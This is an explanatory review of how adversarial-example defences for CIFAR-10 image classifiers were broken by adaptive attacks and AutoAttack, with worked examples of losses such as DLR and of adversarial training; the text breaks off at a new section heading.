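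The average ℓ2 change on CIFAR-10 was now 1.1, which is still too small to see and less than the 1.74 produced by changing every colour value by 8/255. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken. But they would have greatly overstated dropout's strength if they had stopped after their first adaptive attack, and designers who test their own defence can easily stop too early.

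Some of the figures for the uninformed attacker may understate how well the detectors work. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them and found the inner-layer detector very hard to train.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, so they took only one of any two defences that shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way. Most of the papers included an adaptive attack, but at least three did not: a defence based on a Fourier transform, one with a new training loss, and an ensemble of low-precision networks.

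Tramèr and colleagues needed only known techniques for their attacks. They contacted the designers of every defence before publishing, and twelve of the thirteen groups replied and confirmed the results. These replies are useful evidence that the attacks tested the actual defences, given the earlier mistake in the attack on stochastic activation pruning.

Designers often made the mistake of reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues tried to keep their own attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent, because a simple attack is easier to fix when it fails.

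Mixup inference blends the input with other images, at 60% input to 40% other image, and averages the logits over fifteen blends. Its designers tried to attack the whole defence by running several separate attacks and averaging the resulting perturbations, but averaging perturbations that each fail rarely produces one that succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside the attack, so that every gradient came from the full procedure, and accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%. The adversarially trained network underneath scored 42.5% without blending, so almost the entire gain had disappeared.

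With a complicated defence it can be better to aim at the part that decides the answer. One defence, a generative classifier, combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector. Only one of the four terms differed much between classes, and PGD on that term alone brought the classifier's accuracy below 5%. An even simpler attack altered the image until its features inside the network matched those of an image from another class. This fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. (The attacker still has to check the finished image against the full defence, even when the loss covers only part of it.)

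Sometimes the designers had the right loss but hadn't optimised it properly. The ensemble diversity defence trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and its designers reported 48.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. They had used ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the budget. Together these steps can move a colour value by only one budget, while the permitted range is two budgets wide, so an attack that starts near one end can't reach the other. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three attempts per image to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary between classes towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times brought accuracy to 0%.

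### k-Winners-Take-All

One of the thirteen defences masked its gradients deliberately. k-Winners-Take-All keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. If k is 2, a layer that produces 5, 3, 2.9 and 1 passes on 5, 3, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image lowers the 3 to 2.8, the layer passes on 5, 0, 2.9 and 0 instead. These jumps add up over many layers, until the loss looks like a set of small plateaus at different heights. The gradient gives the slope of one plateau but not the drop at its edge.

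The designers reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for an ordinary network with this change, and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. They used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and adversarial examples computed on a separately trained copy, which they described as the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree with that description, because two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally if their training starts from different random weights. Attacks transferred between such networks usually succeed less than half the time, so they would struggle to refute a claim of 50% accuracy.

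Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They reasoned that looking at a wider area would reveal the overall slope that the plateaus hide. At each step, their final attack estimated this slope from 20,000 random points around the image, spread with a standard deviation of 8/255. Over 100 steps that makes two million evaluations per image, which takes a lot of computation but is feasible. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0% and the adversarially trained one's to 0.16%.

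The second number is more surprising, because adversarial training alone gives the same network design, a ResNet-18, over 40%. Adding k-Winners-Take-All removed almost all of that robustness. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to a weak attack used in training, as Athalye and colleagues had for thermometer encoding.

### ME-Net

ME-Net deletes a large share of an image's pixels at random, fills in the gaps with a method for reconstructing incomplete matrices, and classifies the result. Similar defences had already failed, but ME-Net's designers tested it more thoroughly, including with black-box attacks and two attacks they had made for it.

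Both of the specially made attacks in that evaluation did worse than PGD with BPDA, which was a warning sign. The designers had also dealt with the randomness by restarting the attack many times, but this doesn't help much if every step still follows the gradient for one random set of missing pixels.

Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the BPDA result, then added EOT with 40 random sets of missing pixels per step.

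| Network at 8/255 | BPDA alone | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

As with k-Winners-Take-All, combining ME-Net with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, which scored over 40% on the same architecture. This is probably again because the attack used in training was weak, since ME-Net's designers generated the training examples with BPDA and a single random set of missing pixels at each step.

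When Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's random deletion and attacked the remaining classifier, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, although it hadn't been trained on adversarial examples. An ordinary network would score about 0%. Training on damaged images seems to have made the classifier slightly more robust, though its accuracy under attack was still far below the original 35%.

### Inconsistent loss functions

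An attack can also fail with good gradients if it maximises the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even finding the highest possible value might not produce an adversarial example.

Their clearest example is a defence called asymmetrical adversarial training, which they had expected to withstand attack. It was simple, and its designers seemed to have done everything right. It has one detector per class, trained to give high scores to images of that class and low scores to altered images of other classes. An ordinary classifier first proposes a label, and the detector for that label then accepts or rejects the image.

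The designers' attack had two stages. It changed the image until the classifier gave a wrong label, then raised the highest score among all the detectors except the true class's:

maximise max_{i≠y} hᵢ(x′),

where hᵢ is the detector for class i and y is the true class. Suppose the image shows a cat, the classifier now says "dog", and a detector needs a score above 0 to accept. If the dog detector gives −1 and the truck detector gives 2, the loss is 2. Raising the truck score to 3 improves the loss, but the defence only consults the dog detector and still rejects the image. The attack has spent some of its perturbation budget on nothing.

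Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a wrong class, pushed the classifier towards it, and then raised only that class's detector score. They did this for each of the nine wrong classes, using 100 steps per class, and kept the best result. At a threshold that rejects 5% of normal images, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defence, which takes its label directly from the highest-scoring detector, fell from 55% to 37%, again below ordinary adversarial training. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so these figures are probably close to the true ones.

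*The Odds are Odd*, another of the thirteen, failed for a related reason. This detector adds random noise to an image and checks whether the logits change in an unusual way. PGD tends to produce images on which the network is far too confident, and Carlini and Wagner's attack produces images so close to the class boundary that noise tips them back. The detector catches both. Its designers had tried PGD with EOT, which made the images withstand noise but left the confidence abnormal. Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal. They took a normal image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched:

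minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

where z gives the logits and x_t is the normal image. The detection rate fell from the reported 71.4% to 17%. After they added EOT to this new loss, the detector caught none of the images, and the classifier got all of them wrong.

### The other CIFAR-10 results

Eleven of the thirteen evaluations used CIFAR-10, and the other two covered defences for handwritten digits and speech recognition. None used SVHN. The table lists the eight CIFAR-10 defences other than k-Winners-Take-All, ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training. A dash means Tramèr and colleagues quote no comparable figure.

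| Defence | Budget | Designers' result | Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Odds are Odd | 8/255 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Generative classifier | 8/255 | – | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | 0.031 | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR (low-precision ensemble) | 0.1, then 0.031 | 13.5% | 1.5% |
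| Mixup inference | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (detector) | As in the original | – | 0% |

EMPIR's two figures use different budgets, but the comparison still counts against the defence because the new attack did far more damage with less than a third of the original budget.

The error-correcting codes defence had shown an obvious symptom of masking, since it kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. Its designers had cited the same accuracy curve as evidence against masking, because accuracy dropped steeply as the budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues found that a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code made the gradient numerically unstable. When they removed the chain and used a better-behaved loss, accuracy fell below 20%, and targeting each wrong class five times brought it below 5%.

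The Max-Mahalanobis network resembled defensive distillation in that one logit was near 0 and the others were near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant, the remedy used against defensive distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The network classifies an image by finding which of ten fixed points is closest to the image's features, and an attack that moved the features straight towards a wrong point removed the remaining accuracy. An attacker who only reused the old remedy would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness.

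### Does hiding the weights help?

All thirteen defences claimed white-box robustness. A defence that fails in this setting might still work when the attacker can't see the weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested this on nine defences, including k-Winners-Take-All, ensemble diversity, error-correcting codes and The Odds are Odd.

Their adaptive attacker has some or all of the training images and can ask the defence for labels. The attack works like this:

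1. Submit the training images to the defence and record the labels it returns.
2. Train a substitute network on those labels.
3. Add slightly altered images, ask for their labels too, and train again.
4. Run white-box attacks on the substitute and submit the resulting images to the defence.

Mahmood and colleagues compared each defence with an undefended network under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker had all the training images, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points under every attack they tried. Ensemble diversity and k-Winners-Take-All did about as well as the undefended network or slightly worse, and error-correcting codes usually did worse.

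The comparison with an undefended network matters because hiding the weights makes any network harder to attack. In a simpler test where the attacker couldn't ask for labels, the undefended network kept 38.4% accuracy under the most damaging attack, compared with 38.5% for k-Winners-Take-All and 38.1% for error-correcting codes. A paper that reported only the 38.5% could make k-Winners-Take-All look like a real defence, although hiding the weights accounted for practically all of that accuracy.

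The two exceptions on CIFAR-10 were The Odds are Odd, which gained 31.9 points under one of the adaptive attacks, and a defence called Buffer Zones, which gained 66.7. Both can refuse to label an image, and a refused image is no use for training the substitute model. But they also refuse or mislabel many normal images, which lowered clean accuracy by 21 points for The Odds are Odd and 17 for this version of Buffer Zones.

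These results may still overstate how robust the defences are. Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that rely on queries alone, because a little random noise can defeat them. But several of the nine defences use no randomness, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that query-only attacks can match gradient attacks if they run for long enough. Mahmood and colleagues do show that secrecy did not protect most of these defences, even against an attacker working from an imperfect copy.

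### Can thirteen defences stand for the rest?

Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences by hand, so we can't estimate what share of comparable defences would fail from the failure of all thirteen. If the sample had been random, the same result would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 79% would fail. They picked ME-Net partly because it resembled defences that had already failed, and k-Winners-Take-All because its success would have contradicted what researchers believed about masking. They also took only one defence per idea, so a rare idea counts as much as a popular one, and they included neither plain adversarial training nor any defence with a mathematical proof.

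Tramèr and colleagues published every evaluation they started, whatever the result, which guards against the worst kind of selection. Their sample is therefore good evidence that a careful-looking adaptive attack and acceptance at a leading conference don't guarantee a correct robustness score. It is weaker evidence about whether the underlying ideas work. They say some of the techniques may help in another form, and the defences they count as circumvented kept anywhere from 0% to 43.9% (Mixup inference) accuracy under attack.

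*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) draws a broader conclusion, that there is a persistent cycle of proposed and broken defences. It cites the studies of the ten detectors, the nine ICLR defences and these thirteen as evidence. Carlini worked on all three studies, so they are not fully independent.

Newer cases fit the pattern. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), the designers of a defence called Sabre claimed robustness to adaptive attackers without trying an adaptive attack. They also knew that ME-Net had been broken, but compared Sabre with it without saying so.

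In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined a more promising defence, which classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from many layers of the network. It scored 61.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack. Like ME-Net, it had gradients that looked meaningful to people, which many researchers take as a sign of robustness. Zhang and colleagues found that the rule for combining predictions masked the gradient, so they replaced it with a plain average, computed adversarial examples on the modified network, and tested them on the original. Accuracy fell to 32.6%, then to 27.5% with EOT, and to 11.3% with more steps and a different loss. They used only 100 test images, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

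Zhang and colleagues' first version of this attack had a bug. The attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the perturbations came out up to ten times larger than the budget allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. In the corrected study, one program saved the finished images and a separate program tested them against the original data and defence.

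## Can a standard set of attacks replace an adaptive one?

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill and time, and two teams can easily measure different scores for the same defence. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run on any defence without tuning it, so they built AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. They argued that most papers relied on PGD or a weaker attack, and that PGD evaluations often go wrong because of a badly chosen step size or the cross-entropy loss.

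### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Large steps overshoot good points, while very small ones may never reach them. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levelled off after a few steps, so running PGD for 1,000 steps may not test a defence much harder than running it for 50.

Auto-PGD begins with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. The user chooses only the number of steps, and the attack then works like this:

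1. Set the step size to twice the perturbation budget. At 8/255 that is 16 brightness levels, enough to cross the whole permitted range in one step.
2. Compute an ordinary PGD step, but take only three quarters of it and add a quarter of the previous move. This carry-over is called momentum.
3. Keep a copy of the image with the highest loss so far.
4. At preset checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size.
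5. After halving it, return to the saved image and continue from there.

If η is the current step size and Π is the projection, the update for an ℓ∞ budget is

z = Π(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL)),
xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

Suppose a colour value can range from 112 to 128 and has just moved from 118 to 120, and the step size is 4. The next value is 120 + 3 + 0.5 = 123.5 if the gradient points upwards, or 120 − 3 + 0.5 = 117.5 if it points downwards. The 0.5 in both cases is carried over from the earlier upward move.

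With 100 steps, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. For the step size to stay the same at step 22, at least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise the loss. The attack also halves the step size if it was left unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since. The long first interval lets the attack explore, and the shorter later ones let it refine what it has found.

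Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The table gives the average robust accuracy for each loss, with PGD represented by the version that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered the average by more than five points, while the better optimiser lowered it by one or two at most. Auto-PGD is still useful in practice because it doesn't require a search for the right step size, and the best step size for PGD varied a lot between models.

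### The DLR loss

Very large logits can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero, as they did in defensive distillation. The CW margin, −z_y + max_{i≠y} zᵢ, avoids the softmax but still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that depended only on the relative positions of the logits, and proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃),

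where z_π₁ is the largest logit and z_π₃ the third largest. For logits of 200, 50 and 30, with the first class correct, the loss is −(200 − 50)/(200 − 30) = −150/170, or about −0.88. Dividing every logit by 100 gives −1.5/1.7, which is again −0.88. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change it either. The CW margin, by contrast, goes from −150 to −1.5 when the logits are divided by 100.

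The DLR loss is between −1 and 0 when the network classifies an image correctly, and positive only when it misclassifies the image. The denominator steers the attack towards images where the second-highest logit is close to the highest and well above the third, because the predicted class is about to change there.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version that pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

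Targeted-DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2).

The denominator has to change because the target might be the class with the third-largest logit. Then the numerator and the old denominator would be equal, and the loss would stay at −1 with zero gradient. With four logits of 200, 50, 30 and 10 and the third class as the target, the new formula gives −170/180, or −0.94, which the attack can raise.

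On CIFAR-10, the targeted version of the attack tries all nine wrong classes, and it lowered some models' accuracy much more than the untargeted version did. One network kept 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted version with five random restarts, but 35.93% under the targeted one.

### FAB and Square Attack

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) is one of two existing attacks that complete the set. It looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, and uses the gradients of the logits to move towards it. Because it works with the logits directly, it can succeed where large logits have flattened the cross-entropy loss.

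Square Attack uses no gradients. It shifts the colours in a randomly placed square, checks the network's new scores, and keeps the change if it brings the network closer to a mistake. The squares start large and shrink as the search goes on.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gets 100 steps, targeted Auto-PGD and targeted FAB each get 100 steps for each of nine classes, and Square Attack gets 5,000 queries. An image that no attack breaks has therefore undergone 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

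### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models, 36 of them trained on CIFAR-10 and none on SVHN. AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the two measurements differed by 0.03 points. Its designers had tested it with 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD attack, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

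Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, so the smallest differences may not mean much, but the large ones do. One CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy fell from a published 66.9% to 26.93%, and another's fell from 68.7% to 36.45%.

Three CIFAR-10 models show why the attacks need to differ from one another. The Max-Mahalanobis network from Pang and colleagues gives the correct class a logit near 0 and the other classes logits near −200.

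| Attack | Max-Mahalanobis | Jacobian regularisation | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.52% | 93.79% | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 2.06% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.00% | 0.53% | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 0.00% | 58.13% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 71.43% | 20.44% |
| All four | 0.00% | 0.26% | 18.50% |

An evaluator who ran only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on the Max-Mahalanobis network would have reported 89.48% robust accuracy, but the targeted DLR attack, which uses the same optimiser, reduces that to zero. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, FAB didn't fool the network on any image, and Square Attack caused most of the drop in accuracy because it didn't need the gradient.

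Targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable of the four attacks. Across all 49 models, it was always less than 12 points behind the best attack, whereas Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind. On most CIFAR-10 models, the combined score was within a few tenths of a point of the best single attack, so running all four mainly protects against one of them failing badly.

Croce and Hein also ran nine evaluations of randomised defences from three papers. All nine scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points, though they had to estimate the published figure for six of the nine. For these defences they changed the standard settings. They averaged each gradient over 20 random draws, dropped FAB, used untargeted losses, and judged each Square Attack change by its average effect over 20 runs of the network. This is a small adaptation, because someone had to notice that the defence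 was random and change the attack to suit it.

### Four defences tested both ways

Four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked by hand also appear in the AutoAttack study, so the two approaches can be roughly compared.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis | 0.00% | Under 0.5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.00% (budget 0.02) | 0% (budget 0.01) |
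| ME-Net | 18.2% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 26.3% | 32% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 0.16% |

The comparison isn't exact because the two teams did not always use the same networks. For k-Winners-Take-All, one team ran AutoAttack on a DenseNet-121, and the other ran the adaptive attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Even so, AutoAttack would have revealed weaknesses in all four defences. On three of them it came close to the adaptive attack's result or did better, although the ME-Net result came from the version of AutoAttack modified for randomised defences.

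On k-Winners-Take-All, however, an accuracy of 18.50% suggests that the defence still provides some robustness, while the adaptive attack found almost none. Croce and Hein could see that their figure was too high. When they gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%. Square Attack is still a general-purpose attack, but someone had to understand that the defence's output scores were useful to an attacker, even though its gradients were not, to choose to give this attack the extra computation.

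### How a defence can slip past fixed settings

Three of AutoAttack's four components rely on gradients, so a non-differentiable step can stop all three. An adaptive attacker would replace that step on the backward pass, as BPDA does, but a program with fixed settings can't identify the step or choose a replacement. The fourth component, Square Attack, doesn't need gradients, but it has a limited number of queries.

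Randomness weakens Square Attack too. If a good square would bring the network closer to an error by 0.01, but each score carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single comparison of the old and new scores would favour the good square only 53% of the time. FAB returns images very close to the class boundary, so a small random change can move them back across it. A defence that combines randomness with a non-differentiable step could therefore hamper all four attacks.

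It is also harder to decide whether an attack has succeeded when the network is random. In *AutoAttackFix*, a modified copy of the AutoAttack code, Buntender says that the original underperforms on such networks because it uses a single evaluation to decide whether each image fools the network. If an image fools the network one time in ten and does so during that evaluation, the program doesn't run the later attacks on it, which might have found a more reliable adversarial example.

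*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) introduces a two-part defence called DDAD. Its designers tested the whole defence against both AutoAttack and PGD with EOT, and reported the accuracy under PGD with EOT because it was lower. If they had run only AutoAttack, they would have reported a higher accuracy.

Defences that run an optimisation before classifying each image can make the gradient vanish, and they make every attack take much more computation. If the defence takes 100 steps per image, Square Attack's 5,000 queries require 500,000 steps. An evaluator may then cut the attack short or leave the optimisation out of the gradient, and either choice can make the defence look more robust than it is.

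In September 2021, AutoAttack's developers added automatic checks for cases where the standard version might be unsuitable or insufficient, according to the *auto-attack* project page. An evaluator who gets a warning knows to look further, but somebody still has to design the better attack.

### Good optimiser, wrong function

The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence scored 61.8% under AutoAttack, but Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 54.0% using only plain PGD with 500 steps. They suggest that the extra steps helped the attack cope with the randomness.

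Their other results help to locate the fault. They ran Auto-PGD, the same optimiser that AutoAttack uses, on their plain-average version of the defence, using EOT with 100 random draws. The resulting images reduced the real defence's accuracy to 16.4%. They then let the attack search at three times the budget for the first 30% of its steps, at twice the budget for the next 30%, and within the true budget for the rest, which gave 15.3%. With 1,000 steps in total, accuracy fell to 13.8%. The optimiser was evidently good enough, but it needed a better function to optimise. (Keeping the better of this attack and their separate PGD attack on each image gave 10.9%.)

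An existing test could have warned the designers. The evaluator replaces the network's last layer so that every image is known to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the original attack finds one. It did so only 60% of the time.

### Dummy classes

Both k-Winners-Take-All and the ensemble defence had poor gradients. A newer defence, DUCAT, defeats AutoAttack differently, by changing what counts as a wrong answer. As Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, the network has 20 outputs for CIFAR-10's ten classes, one real and one dummy per class. It is trained to label normal pictures of cats "cat" and adversarial ones "dummy cat". When the network is in use, the defence translates "dummy cat" back to "cat".

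Suppose an attacked picture of a cat gets a logit of 5 for "cat", 6 for "dummy cat" and 4 for "dog". A standard attack is designed to raise any other output above "cat", and "dummy cat" is already higher. But the defence maps "dummy cat" back to "cat", so the attack meets its objective without causing an error. Training has made the dummy class the easiest alternative to reach, so the gradient keeps leading the attack there.

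A real success requires some other class to beat both outputs for the true class:

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < max over i ∉ {y, y+K} of zᵢ,

where K is the number of real classes and y + K is the dummy for class y. Yu and colleagues built their attack, DAWA, around this condition. It maximises a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the real class and one for its dummy. The logits are first divided by the gap between the two largest, to avoid numerical problems. The weight on the real class is

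α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_{y+K}))),

and the dummy gets 1 − α. With c = 2, close to the value that worked best, the cat example gives α = 0.12. The attack therefore puts 88% of the weight on "dummy cat", the output that currently protects the defence.

| DUCAT combined with | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps with targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
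| MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

These are CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. MART and consistency training are variants of adversarial training. Three steps of DAWA lowered the accuracy of the network in the top row more than the full AutoAttack did. Yu and colleagues give slightly different figures for the same defence in an opening chart (56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer version of DAWA), but the gap is about 30 points in both cases.

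AutoAttack's optimisers could probably have found these adversarial examples if someone had rewritten their losses to include the dummy classes. Running them for longer with the original losses would help much less, because those losses would still direct the attack towards the dummy class. DUCAT is therefore a clearer argument for adaptive attacks than k-Winners-Take-All, where extra queries alone removed more than half of the remaining accuracy.

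### Is 8/255 the right budget?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack's usual setting, which allows changes of 8/255, is unrealistically strong because a simple detector can spot the changes. Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine patterns, and then uses an ordinary classifier to tell altered images from normal ones.

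Lorenz and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, which fooled it on every image. A detector that used only the images caught all of the ones AutoAttack had altered. It missed 43% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack and 53% of those from DeepFool, another attack that looks for small changes. They therefore proposed counting an attack as successful only if it also escapes detection, and AutoAttack scored 0% here by that measure.

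This is a reasonable point about practical systems, but it has little bearing on whether a classifier is robust. An undefended network can be fooled with a perturbation much smaller than 8/255, so AutoAttack changed the images more than it had to, while the other two attacks looked for the smallest change. The attacks also didn't try to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner had already shown that detectors that do well against an attacker unaware of them often fail once the attacker knows about them, and this experiment doesn't rule that out for the Fourier detector.

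Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller budgets on ImageNet and on photographs of celebrities, and still found AutoAttack easier to detect than the alternatives. They doubt that CIFAR-10 results carry over to larger images. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images, compared with 4% at 64 by 64. This is evidence that detection gets easier as images get larger, but it doesn't establish whether a defence that ranks highly on CIFAR-10 would also rank highly on larger photographs.

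AutoAttack can also be too strong for some comparisons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers behave well, found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. The study instead used a combination of FGSM and PGD to compare ordinary models with one another. The resulting scores suit that purpose but shouldn't be read as estimates of worst-case robustness.

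### Minimal test or sufficient test?

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense" and did not claim it was the ultimate attack. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the benchmark built around AutoAttack, invites outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack signals that a score may be too high. This is partly to keep new defences from becoming tailored to AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues go further and say that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences they examined.

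AutoAttack is still useful as a minimum test. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a fast form of adversarial training and reports 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Accuracy was almost nine points lower under AutoAttack, even though the attack required no knowledge of the defence.

Many papers nevertheless treat AutoAttack as conclusive. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation to date and uses it to rule out gradient masking. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it "to ensure a reliable assessment" so that the study can focus on network design. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) cites a higher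 AutoAttack score as part of its evidence against obfuscated gradients, along with a check that the gain holds as attacks get stronger. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) says AutoAttack is popular because it is reliable.

How much an adaptive attack adds depends on the defence. AutoAttack has done well on adversarially trained networks with ordinary layers, no randomness and one output per class, and these may give an adaptive attacker little to adapt to. A high AutoAttack score is weaker evidence that a defence does not mask its gradients, because k-Winners-Take-All masked its gradients on purpose and still kept 18.50% accuracy. A defence with a new component needs an attack aimed at that component, whatever its AutoAttack score.

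Some researchers also shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, and uses a quarter of the test images, on the grounds that FAB poses little threat to its models and that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early. This is plausible for the adversarially trained networks it studies, but the second assumption was badly wrong for ensemble diversity, where going from 50 steps to 250 halved the measured accuracy. With 2,500 images, a score near 60% also has a sampling error of about two points in either direction, which is larger than many reported gains.

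## Which defences have kept their gains?

Adversarial training and its close variants have kept most of their reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on these networks, robust accuracy was usually less than six points below the published scores. As of April 2026, the best score on RobustBench at 8/255 is 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for the original network from Mądry and colleagues. Most of the difference came from more training images and networks large enough to use them.

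### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could submit:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the same problem that PGD tries to solve, so the training procedure contains an attack:

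1. Take a batch of training images and run PGD on them against the current network, often for ten steps.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their original labels.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
4. Discard the altered images and start again with the next batch, since the network they were designed to fool has changed.

Adversarial training with ten-step PGD takes nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

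The formula doesn't rule out gradient masking. A network that makes the training attack fail will have a low training loss, even if adversarial examples exist elsewhere in the permitted range. A one-step attack uses a single gradient, so the network may only need to make that gradient misleading. PGD with ten small steps from a random starting point is harder to defeat, because it uses gradients from ten places that change each time the image comes up. The network would have to distort the loss along every path PGD might take, and becoming robust is probably the easier way to lower the loss. This argument describes what training tends to do and doesn't prove anything about a given network, so later attacks on these networks matter.

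TRADES, a widely used variant from 2019, gives separate weight to accuracy and stability. Write p(x) for the network's probabilities on image x. The loss is

−log p_y(x) + β · max over δ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)),

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. Suppose a network gives a picture a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, and an attack moves both to 50%. The loss in plain adversarial training is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With β = 5, the TRADES loss is 0.11 for the original picture plus 5 × 0.37 for the disagreement, or about 1.9. Nearly all of the pressure is on making the two predictions agree, and a smaller β would shift it towards clean accuracy.

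### Published scores and AutoAttack scores

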